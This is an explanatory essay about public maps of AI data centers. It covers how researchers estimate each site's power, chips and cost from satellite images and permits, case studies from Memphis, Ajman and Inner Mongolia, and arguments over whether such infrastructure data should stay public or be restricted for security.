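# Public maps of AI data centers and their use to attackers

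## What public maps of AI data centers show and how they are made

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with chips specialized for training or running AI models. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Companies disclose only some facts about these sites, so outsiders have begun to keep their own records. Research institutes, a US government laboratory, news outlets, commercial directories and volunteers publish maps of data center locations, and the more detailed maps include estimates of each site's power, chips and cost.

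The mapmakers use open-source investigation, which relies on material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, permits and news. Utilities can use the maps to plan for demand on the grid, and investors use them to see whose construction is late. The maps are also used for verification, which means checking whether a company or state does what it has claimed or agreed to do.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes one of the most detailed free maps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the map in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A year later the map covers 99 sites in several countries. Their computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead, which is nearly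 twice the peak demand of New York City. Anyone may download the data and reuse it with credit, under the terms in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025).

Even so, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the map covers only 46% of the AI computing deployed worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably under 100 megawatts. Sites of that size attract less news coverage but can together hold a significant amount of computing.

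### What stands on the site

Inside an AI data center, the chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall, arranged in rows in large halls. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in AI) and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that this power density makes the buildings unusual and accounts for much of the equipment around them.

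Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, where transformers change the voltage before the power reaches the halls. Many sites also have their own power plants, usually gas turbines, which sometimes run the site until the grid connection is ready. Backup generators, mostly diesel, take over when the main supply fails.

AI chips are packed so densely that air conditioning can't remove their heat fast enough. Instead, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Some sites release the heat through cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates. Others use air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that draw outside air over their coils. Both need open air and fans, often in long rows on the roof or beside the building, which is the main reason a large AI data center is hard to hide.

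### How Epoch AI finds and studies a site

Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, other people's databases, social media posts and its own older list of GPU clusters. It sometimes finds one site while researching another. While looking into a Meta site in Ohio, for example, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. The team can start looking for a site with only a rough location, and in one case the name of a county was enough. The team mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it adds a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks likely.

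Next the team looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but rarely has all three. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less let an analyst count the fans on each cooling unit. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are much too coarse for that, but they are frequent and detailed enough to show when land was cleared and buildings appeared. The team occasionally uses drone video and thermal images too.

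Permits provide many details that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Applications may also include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online, and the team uses AI tools to search for them. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but it is becoming less reliable because some of the largest new sites have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

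Company statements are the last main source. A developer's annual report may give a site's power capacity, and Elon Musk has posted about his companies' sites on X. The team then compares its sources. For one OpenAI site in Texas, it had six estimates of the power per building, some from direct reports and some from its own calculations. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the team settled on 147.

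### From fans to megawatts

There is usually no direct report of a data center's power, so researchers look for clues such as cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team wants to know power first because it can then estimate computing capacity and cost, and that cooling is a useful clue when little else is available (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

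Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

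IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power. Dividing that capacity by the "cooling overhead" gives an estimate of the IT power. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, the team assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

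Here is how the first step worked at one site. Satellite images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From that the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit for the same site put the capacity of the towers at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

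144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures for cooling capacity are within 1% of each other, but IT power still has to be estimated from them. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the IT power would be about 175 to 210 megawatts, depending on how much of the overhead the cooling capacity covers.

The team has obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimate was nearly perfect in both. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, since the team used the same reference data to tune it. A more useful guide for other sites is that about 80% of the IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.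 For a site listed at 500 megawatts, that range is roughly 360 to 700 megawatts.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size.

### Chips and cost

Power is the firmest of the estimates. To get from power to computing capacity, the team has to know which chips are in the building, and in most cases it doesn't. It infers them from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then divides:

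Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the processors, memory and networking that surround the AI chips. The map shows the result in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

A wrong guess about a site's chips makes the estimate of its computing capacity wrong too. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public log of changes to the database, records that on November 6, 2026, the team revised its view of which chips a Huawei site in China contains. The estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while the power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

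Epoch AI calculates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utilities. It uses the same rate for every site, whatever the hardware or year, so the map's cost figures add no information beyond its power figures.

### Other public maps

Most of the alternatives cover many more sites but give less detail about each one. They also tend to include data centers of every kind, with no reliable way to identify the ones used for AI.

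Several of the other maps take their data from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *How to map data centers* tells contributors to look for large cooling systems, generators, limited parking and nearby substations, then to draw the building's outline and add its name and operator if they know them. Contributors can also mark sites under construction. Another mapper should be able to verify every entry on the ground or from a reliable source, so the guide warns against adding estimated technical figures.

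Volunteers tested that rule in July 2026. LunaLune's proposal, *Data center technical attributes* (2026), would have added official fields for total power, IT power and the floor area that holds computing equipment, but it was voted down. Opponents mostly argued that nobody could check the numbers, and a few also raised confidentiality or trade secrets. Researchers can still use OpenStreetMap to estimate power without these fields. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) matched data center addresses to the map's building outlines, measured the floor area, and used it to predict power capacity where no figure was available.

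OpenStreetMap's main map doesn't show data centers, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:telecom=data center*, but other sites do. One is Open Infrastructure Map, which shows power and telecommunications equipment from OpenStreetMap's database. According to *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026), the database holds tens of millions of power-related objects, including overhead lines, substations and some underground and undersea cables. The same paper reports that parallel circuits appear as one line, 15% to 30% of US lines have no recorded voltage, and the database has no information on electrical ratings or demand.

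One of the mapmakers is a US government laboratory, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does research for the Department of Energy. Its *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) introduced a free atlas of data centers across the United States, with layers for fiber-optic cable, electricity and water, and projections of where large new sites are likely to go. Users can download all of it. The underlying dataset, the laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, takes its locations from OpenStreetMap. It lists each facility's position, name, operator and footprint where volunteers have supplied them, but has no field for power or cooling capacity.

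Maps that show data centers alongside other infrastructure have become common. Rice University's *Interactive map shows what's driving data center growth across the US* describes one that includes fiber networks, transmission lines and power plants. NREL, a US national energy research laboratory, has another with transmission lines and fiber. The news site Business Insider published a map with the locations of more than 1,200 US data centers. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) combined these locations with substations from OpenStreetMap to study where there is room for more data centers.

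Data center operators that rent out space enter their own sites in commercial directories so that customers can find them. Data Center Map's *About our Data* reports 13,525 listings worldwide, of which 12,634 have coordinates and 5,010 have a power figure. Coverage is less complete for data centers that companies or governments run for their own use.

The most detailed product, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, is not public. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells it to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. The model follows more than 5,000 facilities using public material: property records, permits, satellite images and records obtained under freedom-of-information laws, which oblige public bodies to release certain information. It gives each site's capacity, with forecasts to 2032, and estimates who uses the site, in some cases down to how much of a building OpenAI or Anthropic uses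 for training.

### What satellite images cannot show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the fullest public account of these limits. It was written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's map, so it is not an outside review of that project.

Ordinary satellite cameras record the outsides of buildings in daylight. Chips, racks and indoor chillers are out of view, although images taken before the roof goes on may hint at how many rows of racks a hall will hold. An analyst can count fans but can't tell how fast they are turning, so the images give a site's capacity but not its actual consumption. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and a substation next to a data hall may be unrelated to it.

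Images are most useful for tracking construction, where they have shown company announcements to be wrong. They are much less useful once a site is finished, because little changes from month to month except the cars in the parking lot. The Federation of American Scientists also considers them a poor way to find data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic and smaller data centers may occupy part of an existing building. Clouds block the view in some regions, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

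According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in late 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power levels are hard to determine from satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly says that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The cooling estimates have since weakened the argument about power, but the argument about chips still looks right, since Epoch AI gets its chip types from ownership and sales data and not from the images. It is also often unknown who is using the chips, because the rental deals between AI companies and cloud companies are frequently secret.

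### Five layers of information

Arguments about "publishing a data center's location" often run together several kinds of information that differ a great deal in how easily an outsider can get them. It helps to separate five:

1. Location: where the site is, usually with its name and operator.
2. Outside layout: the buildings, roads, fences and equipment visible from above.
3. Power and cooling capacity: how much electricity the site can use and how much heat it can remove.
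4. Hidden connections: buried power cables, fiber and water pipes, and which of them serve the site.
5. Security arrangements: guards, cameras, access controls and daily routines.

| Map | Location | Outside layout | Power and cooling capacity | Hidden connections | Security arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes, in labeled satellite images over time | Yes, estimated | No | No |
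| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Yes | Outlines and floor area | No | Fiber, electricity and water networks in the area | No |
| OpenStreetMap with Open Infrastructure Map | Yes | Outlines | No standard field | Some underground cables | No |
| Data Center Map | For 93% of listings | Building size for some | Power for 37% of listings | No | No |
| SemiAnalysis (paid) | Yes | Facility size | Yes, with likely users | Not advertised | Not advertised |

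The fourth column needs careful reading because a map of fiber and power networks shows what runs through an area but not which cable feeds which building. The second and fifth layers also overlap slightly, since a sharp image can show a fence or an entrance, though not who is watching them.

All of this information is dual use. The location and capacity figures that let a reporter check a company's claims could also help a saboteur or a hostile state choose a target. People disagree about how useful the information is to attackers, and about which layers, if any, the mapmakers should withhold.

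## The case for publishing

People who want the maps to stay public make two arguments. One is that publication does good, because outsiders catch things that companies and regulators miss or keep to themselves. The other is that publication does little harm, because nobody can hide a building that covers tens of football fields. The arguments are independent. Large benefits could justify publishing maps that help attackers a little, and there is no reason to object to a harmless map even if it has few benefits.

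Most of the evidence for the benefits of publishing comes from individual sites where someone compared an official account with aerial or satellite images. The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee.

### The Memphis turbines

In June 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened an AI data center called Colossus in South Memphis. The company ran gas turbines on the site until the local utility could supply enough power. That August the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the turbines had no air permit and that the Shelby County Health Department believed temporary turbines didn't need one.

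The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal organization, disagreed. Its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) listed four turbines of 16 megawatts and at least 14 of 2.5 megawatts, about 100 megawatts in all. The center found no sign that xAI had applied for a permit, and argued that the four large turbines needed one before installation, even if they were temporary.

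The company kept adding turbines. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on March 31, 2025, showed 35 of them. Local officials said only 15 were in use. Idle and running turbines look much alike in ordinary photographs, so the law center obtained thermal images in April. These showed nearly all 35 giving off heat, the center announced in May (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025).

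By then residents were complaining to the county. Data Center Dynamics reported that county commissioners asked the health department to hold off on approving the turbines until it had heard from the public, and the department set a hearing for April 25. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue under the Clean Air Act. It cited new satellite images showing that some of the smaller turbines were gone but three larger ones had appeared.

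On July 2, 2025, the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). In an image from October 19, the Federation of American Scientists counted 12.

When the photographs showed 35 turbines, xAI had a permit for none of them. Documents from the time show that the health department was saying in August 2024 that no permit was necessary, and that xAI's application was still pending in May 2025. They don't support the Federation of American Scientists' account, which is that xAI received an offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and so would have exceeded its allowance by 20. Officials said that 15 turbines were running, and the county later allowed 15.

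The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit two weeks after it was granted. On December 15, 2025, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one, after what the Tri-State Defender described as a seven-hour hearing. The Memphis Flyer reported that the health department's lawyers said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told them temporary turbines needed no permit. It also reported that xAI's lawyers said air quality had improved since the turbines arrived, and cited a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in three areas of Memphis. A month later the EPA confirmed that large gas turbines do need permits, which the NAACP called a rebuke to local officials. The permit expires on January 2, 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025).

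The pictures established the number of turbines and showed that officials were wrong about how many were running. The law center had already said, seven months before the flight, that xAI was running turbines without permits. It's harder to credit the pictures with the removals, because some of the turbines would probably have gone anyway. They were a stopgap from the start, and by May 2025 the local utility was supplying the site with 150 megawatts and preparing to supply 150 more.

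The Memphis case is mainly evidence for independent checking from above, and only indirectly for a public map of every large site. The law center worked from a chartered flight and from images of a site that everyone in the neighborhood could already find. Epoch AI's map opened in November 2025, four months after the county issued the permit. The map played a part only at the end, when the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in an image that Epoch AI had obtained, labeled and put online for free. That was a real contribution, since few neighborhood groups can charter an aircraft or pay for a recent high-resolution image.

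### A larger plant in Mississippi

Later events give less support to the idea that exposure changes behavior. xAI built a second data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis near the state line, and put its main power plant across the line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told the company that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary, so they needed no air permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026 over at least 27 turbines.

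Emails from regulators showed many more turbines, 59 in total, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* gives a peak of 69, based on court documents and state records. By July 2026 the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, rivaling the largest power plants in the state, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

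Just over a year after the Memphis photographs, the same company had nearly twice as many unpermitted turbines across the state line. Images helped expose them. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal drone footage to report that the plant was breaking clean air rules. But the full count came from regulators' records, and a map of data centers would not have provided it.

The outcome is still open. In July the company said that removing the turbines would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). On October 30 a federal judge let the NAACP's suit go ahead and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In November Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi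 Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. The court refused in October. Residents have a strong claim to know what is going on at the site, but if the government is right about its importance, a hostile state might also want to damage it.

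### A building in Ajman and a campus in Inner Mongolia

In Memphis the public learned about pollution. Outsiders have also used images to check how fast companies and countries are building.

Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with free satellite images. The first announcement was accurate. An image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel doesn't look close to complete until August.

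The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The image and the announcement are also 18 days apart, although that is very little time to finish the foundations and put up the steel. A bigger qualification is that Khazna itself disclosed the more important delay. It had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and the April update moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. The images showed that the company had exaggerated its progress, but anyone who read the update closely already knew that the project was late.

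Such checks matter more when governments are making decisions about the buildings. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the Emirates, and anyone judging that decision has reason to ask whether the data centers that would hold the chips exist yet.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses Epoch AI's methods to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The researchers left out the North zone because its buildings have far less cooling equipment and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, and the researchers used a model to estimate their combined IT power at 286 megawatts.

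Next the researchers looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts", which indicate that they were moving. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the map's entry for the site, lists its working capacity as 170 megawatts.

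The researchers inferred Horinger's chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months from sale to use, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, so the headline figure for Horinger is 7% of Colossus 2. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger corresponds to between 3% and 12%.

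The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and judging whether the restrictions work depends partly on knowing how much computing China has. Intelligence agencies can presumably make their own estimates, but journalists can't inspect the reasoning behind them. They can check Cottier and Bye's estimates because the calculations are in a public spreadsheet. Such public estimates might also help verify future agreements between states about AI.

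The rough size of the gap is more reliable than the exact percentage, because a wrong guess about the chips can throw such an estimate far off, as it did at the other Huawei site. Comparing two sites also can't show how much computing each country has in total. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and China may have much more computing spread across smaller sites.

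### How much detail the checks needed

These cases are good evidence that outsiders should be able to check what companies and officials say, but they don't show that every detail of every site has to be public. Residents of South Memphis already knew where the data center was, but they lacked a count of the turbines and proof that the turbines were running. The Ajman check needed dated images of one construction site and would have worked without any figure for the site's capacity. Most readers would have learned as much from the Horinger estimate if Epoch AI had named only the region.

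Memphis is a good argument against the compromise of showing the details only to regulators. The health department there had decided that the turbines needed no permit, and local officials had reported fewer than half of the turbines that were running. Confidential evidence would have gone to the people who had made these mistakes. In a case like that, someone outside the government needs to have the evidence and be free to publish it.

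Publication also lets outsiders correct errors in the maps. Epoch AI noticed its own mistake at the Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the result was absurdly high, but a subtler error could go unnoticed for years if nobody else knew which building to check. A reader who doubts the Horinger estimate can buy similar images, count the cooling towers, and argue that the researchers should have included the North zone. If Epoch AI had withheld the location, that reader would have to take the 7% figure on trust.

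It's also hard to know in advance which details will matter. A mapmaker interested in computing capacity could easily have left out a row of temporary turbines as irrelevant.

These arguments support publishing findings with enough evidence for someone else to repeat the work, usually the site's location and its outside layout on the date of the check. They give much less reason to keep publishing new, detailed images of a finished site when nothing about it is disputed.

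### Tom Brown's defense of open grid data

The clearest defense of the claim that publication does little harm comes from a related dispute over maps of the power grid. In January 2026, after an arson attack in Berlin, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that information about critical infrastructure (facilities whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or security) should no longer be openly available. The energy researcher Tom Brown replied in *Open grid data has a huge public benefit* (2026), and much of his reply also applies to data centers.

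Brown first describes who uses the maps. Researchers at the European Commission used an open model of the European grid to study how new power lines would reduce the renewable energy wasted when existing lines are full. The World Bank uses OpenStreetMap's grid data to plan rural electrification in 58 countries. Developers of wind farms, batteries and data centers use the maps to look for places to connect to the grid. In *Why our society needs free and open power grid data*, Hernandez Denyer, Lacombe and colleagues (2026) count more than 10,000 publications that use OpenStreetMap's power data. They also point out that the official alternatives are poor, with published figures for the total length of the world's transmission lines ranging from 6 million to 7.6 million kilometers.

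Some of these users could manage with restricted access. Brown says a database from the US Department of Homeland Security was critical for coordinating the response to Hurricane Harvey in 2017, but emergency services can use a closed database just as well. Public access matters more to people who can't easily ask the owner for the data, such as a small developer, or a researcher who suspects a grid company of running up costs.

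Brown's main point about harm is that pylons and substations are visible from the ground and in satellite images. Anyone capable of attacking them could find them with little effort, and hostile states have much better sources than a volunteer map.

Brown then imagines a government that bans road maps to confuse its enemies. The ban would fail because people would still have old copies, and anyone could redraw the maps from satellite images. The public would also lose something very useful. He thinks a ban on grid maps would have the same result. Copies of OpenStreetMap's grid data exist in thousands of places, if not millions, and other countries would keep hosting them.

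At least one security agency has agreed with him. According to Hernandez Denyer and colleagues, the Department of Homeland Security weighed the risks and benefits of public grid data and, starting in 2022, made data on existing and planned transmission lines available to anyone in the world.

Brown would still withhold security protocols, software versions, the positions of security cameras, and the exact routes of underground cables and pipelines, because publishing them would help an adversary without benefiting the public. Of the five layers of information about a data center, he would publish the location and outside layout and withhold the hidden connections and security arrangements.

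His essay is about the grid, so it doesn't cover the remaining details, data centers' power and cooling capacity. Hernandez Denyer and colleagues accept that grid companies may keep similar figures, capacities and loads, to themselves. They describe a tool that lets a company combine its private figures with OpenStreetMap's public positions on its own secure computers. Epoch AI's map exists to publish data centers' capacity, so the grid argument applies to it only in part.

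OpenStreetMap's database also holds some buried cables, although Brown writes that it covers only visible equipment above ground. Hernandez Denyer and colleagues say that volunteers may add buried cables only in exceptional cases, and propose recording that two points are connected without drawing the route. They admit that other volunteers would then struggle to verify the entry.

### Visible from the road, searchable from anywhere

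Unlike a pylon, an AI data center often can't be identified by sight. A passerby at Horinger would see rows of nearly identical buildings, and identifying the ones that probably hold AI chips took commercial images and knowledge of cooling equipment. The plant at Southaven is hard to see from the road. The visibility part of Brown's argument therefore applies to the building itself, but much of what a map adds is the owner, purpose and size.

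Seeing a data center in person is also different from being able to look it up. Someone who lives near one knows about that site, while a visitor to Epoch AI's map can compare 99 sites by power or cost in a few minutes. That could help an attacker with target selection, which means choosing what to attack and finding where it is. It helps much less with attack planning, which requires knowledge of a site's protection and routines that the public maps don't contain. The comparison with road maps is weak here as well, because a road map shows many roads without marking any as the most valuable.

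Old copies do less to keep information public for data centers than for the grid. Epoch AI's map grew from 13 sites to 99 in a year, so a copy from its first month lacks most of the current list. If Epoch AI closed the map now, copies of the 99 sites would still circulate, but nobody could download the sites it found later.

Defenders of the maps answer most of these concerns by arguing that the same facts are easy to look up elsewhere. Companies announce their largest sites, and Epoch AI learns of many of them that way. Hernandez Denyer and colleagues note that mapping services have shown substations for over 20 years, because people have to drive to them, and that AI chatbots now describe power equipment anywhere in the world. They estimate that one good mapping expert could chart Germany's critical power infrastructure from Google Maps in about a week.

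A hostile state can easily spare a week, so the reply is convincing about states. It is less convincing about people with little skill or patience, because a published map gives them the results of an expert's week of work. Hernandez Denyer and colleagues anticipate this worry. They argue that if amateurs can easily do harm, professionals can do it on a large scale, and that the right response is to use open data to find and fix the weak spots. That seems right as long-term advice, but repairs take years, and amateurs can also use the map in the meantime.

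The German firm dvlp.energy helps developers find land for energy projects and depends on open grid data to do it. Its *Less transparency does not protect critical infrastructure* (2026) cites Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid, damage to cables in the Baltic Sea, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Attackers reached the Ukrainian and Iranian targets even though their locations or inner workings were officially secret, and the firm argues that the Baltic cable routes would have been just as easy to find without official charts. All of these examples involve states or other professional attackers, so they don't show whether secrecy would stop an amateur. A list of successful attacks also can't show how many others secrecy prevented.

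### Kerckhoffs's principle

Brown also appeals to a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short piece of information that the users can change at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: assume that the enemy knows the system. In Brown's version, the designers of a power grid should assume that their opponents know it in detail.

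The rule works well for ciphers because a key is hard to guess and easy to replace. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so someone who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still has no practical way to decrypt the messages. If the key leaks, the users pick a new one.

A building has no close equivalent to a cryptographic key. Its owner can't change its location after a leak, and no physical barrier is as strong as a 128-bit key. Brown himself says that complete security everywhere is impossible against determined attackers, and he recommends layers of protection that slow them down. But if defense works by delaying attackers and making them less likely to succeed, being hard to find could be another layer, though a thin one.

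Kerckhoffs's principle is also a rule about design, not publication. A company that follows it protects its data center as if every attacker had the address, whether or not anyone publishes the address. Cryptographers have a separate reason to publish their designs, because outside experts can then find flaws before people rely on the cipher. Outside experts could find flaws in a building too, but fixing them might take months of construction.

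Nobody should rely on a secret that is bound to get out, and that part of Kerckhoffs's principle still holds. Hundreds of construction workers and the office that issued the permits know where a large data center is, so hiding its location is a poor defense. Most of the items Brown would keep private fit this reasoning, since a company can change its security protocols or move its cameras after a leak, much as it would change a key. Underground cables don't fit, because moving them is slow and expensive. Brown wants their routes kept private simply because the harm of publishing them outweighs the benefit. That is a sensible test, and it would work just as well for the rest of the list without Kerckhoffs's principle.

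Brown would rely on redundancy, spare equipment and fast repair instead of secrecy. This approach suits a power grid, where operators can often send power around a broken line. A company that lost its largest AI data center could move some of the work elsewhere, but it would be short of computing capacity until it rebuilt.

Hernandez Denyer and colleagues also claim that public data puts pressure on owners to fix weaknesses that would otherwise stay hidden. This is plausible, and if true, security would become a reason to publish the maps, because they would make the sites safer. But they don't name an owner who improved a site's protection because of a public map, and neither does Brown.

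## The case for restricting

Much of the push to publish less about infrastructure comes from Germany. It gained strength after an arson attack on Berlin's power grid in January 2026, and it concerns electricity and water, not AI data centers. Its supporters mostly accept that open data is useful, but they think security should come first when the two conflict. Several of their arguments would apply equally well to a public map of AI data centers.

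### Who wants less published

Chancellor Friedrich Merz said, "The protection of critical infrastructure should come before the wish for transparency," according to osna.fm's *German Coalition Agrees to Restrict Critical Infrastructure Data*. He wants federal and state governments to review how much they disclose about key facilities and make that information less accessible, according to the Bundesregierung's *Better protection for infrastructure in Germany*.

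On January 28 Merz's coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats adopted a resolution, *Schutz Kritischer Infrastrukturen durch angemessene Transparenzregeln* (2026). The parties accept that publication duties serve legitimate interests, but they hold that public information makes attacks, spying and sabotage easier for domestic extremists and foreign powers. Where protecting selected infrastructure requires it, they would make secrecy the default and require a reason for publication.

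Berlin's state government took a similar line. Franziska Giffey, then the senator responsible for energy, appeared before a committee of the state parliament on January 12. Philipp Bertram of the Left party recalled that the government had spoken that morning of an urgent need to change the transparency rules. He asked whether the existing exceptions were already enough (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). Some of Berlin's Greens also want tighter handling of sensitive data. Their motion *Damit uns keener wat kann* limits transparency to market data and excludes the "security architecture".

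Industry groups had asked for changes within days of the Berlin arson attack. BDEW, the association of German energy and water companies, complained that the law made grid operators present sensitive information to the public "on a silver platter" (Clean Energy Wire, *Berlin arson attack power outage triggers calls to put security over transparency*). Holger Lösch of BDI, the main industry federation, said transparency must not expose points of attack (Meza, 2026, *Germany's energy infrastructure risks move into focus after Berlin power grid sabotage*).

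In April, BDEW (2026) followed up by listing eight sets of rules it wants changed, including those on permits, public tenders and freedom of information. BDEW wants public maps to be less detailed and less current, with the details given only to people who need them. It also calls transparency a basic principle of a free democracy.

The fullest argument comes from BDK, a union of criminal investigators, whose *Wenn öffentliche staatliche Informationen zum Sicherheitsrisiko werden* (September 2026) links the danger to AI. The union says there is no evidence that recent saboteurs used government publications, but it is concerned about what future saboteurs could do.

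Alrich (2025), a security consultant, comes close to this position without asking for fewer maps of AI data centers. *What could possibly go wrong?* objected to a project by the research organization MITRE to map US critical infrastructure and the connections within it. Alrich wrote that "the map itself is the risk", but wanted MITRE to control access to the map rather than abandon it, because it would be very useful after a hurricane.

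The other example is the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), which describes AI data centers as increasingly lucrative targets for sabotage and war. Its main recommendations are federal security standards, more spare capacity and better coordination between agencies. The people who worked out the argument for restriction in detail were discussing power grids, not data centers, so applying it to Epoch AI's map means extending it.

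### Choosing a target

One argument is that a ranked list saves an attacker the work of choosing a target. BDK makes a similar point about power grids, where public records can help an outsider pick out the few installations that many others depend on. The argument may apply even more strongly to data centers, since they are easier than substations to mistake for something else, and Epoch AI's map lets visitors sort them by power or cost.

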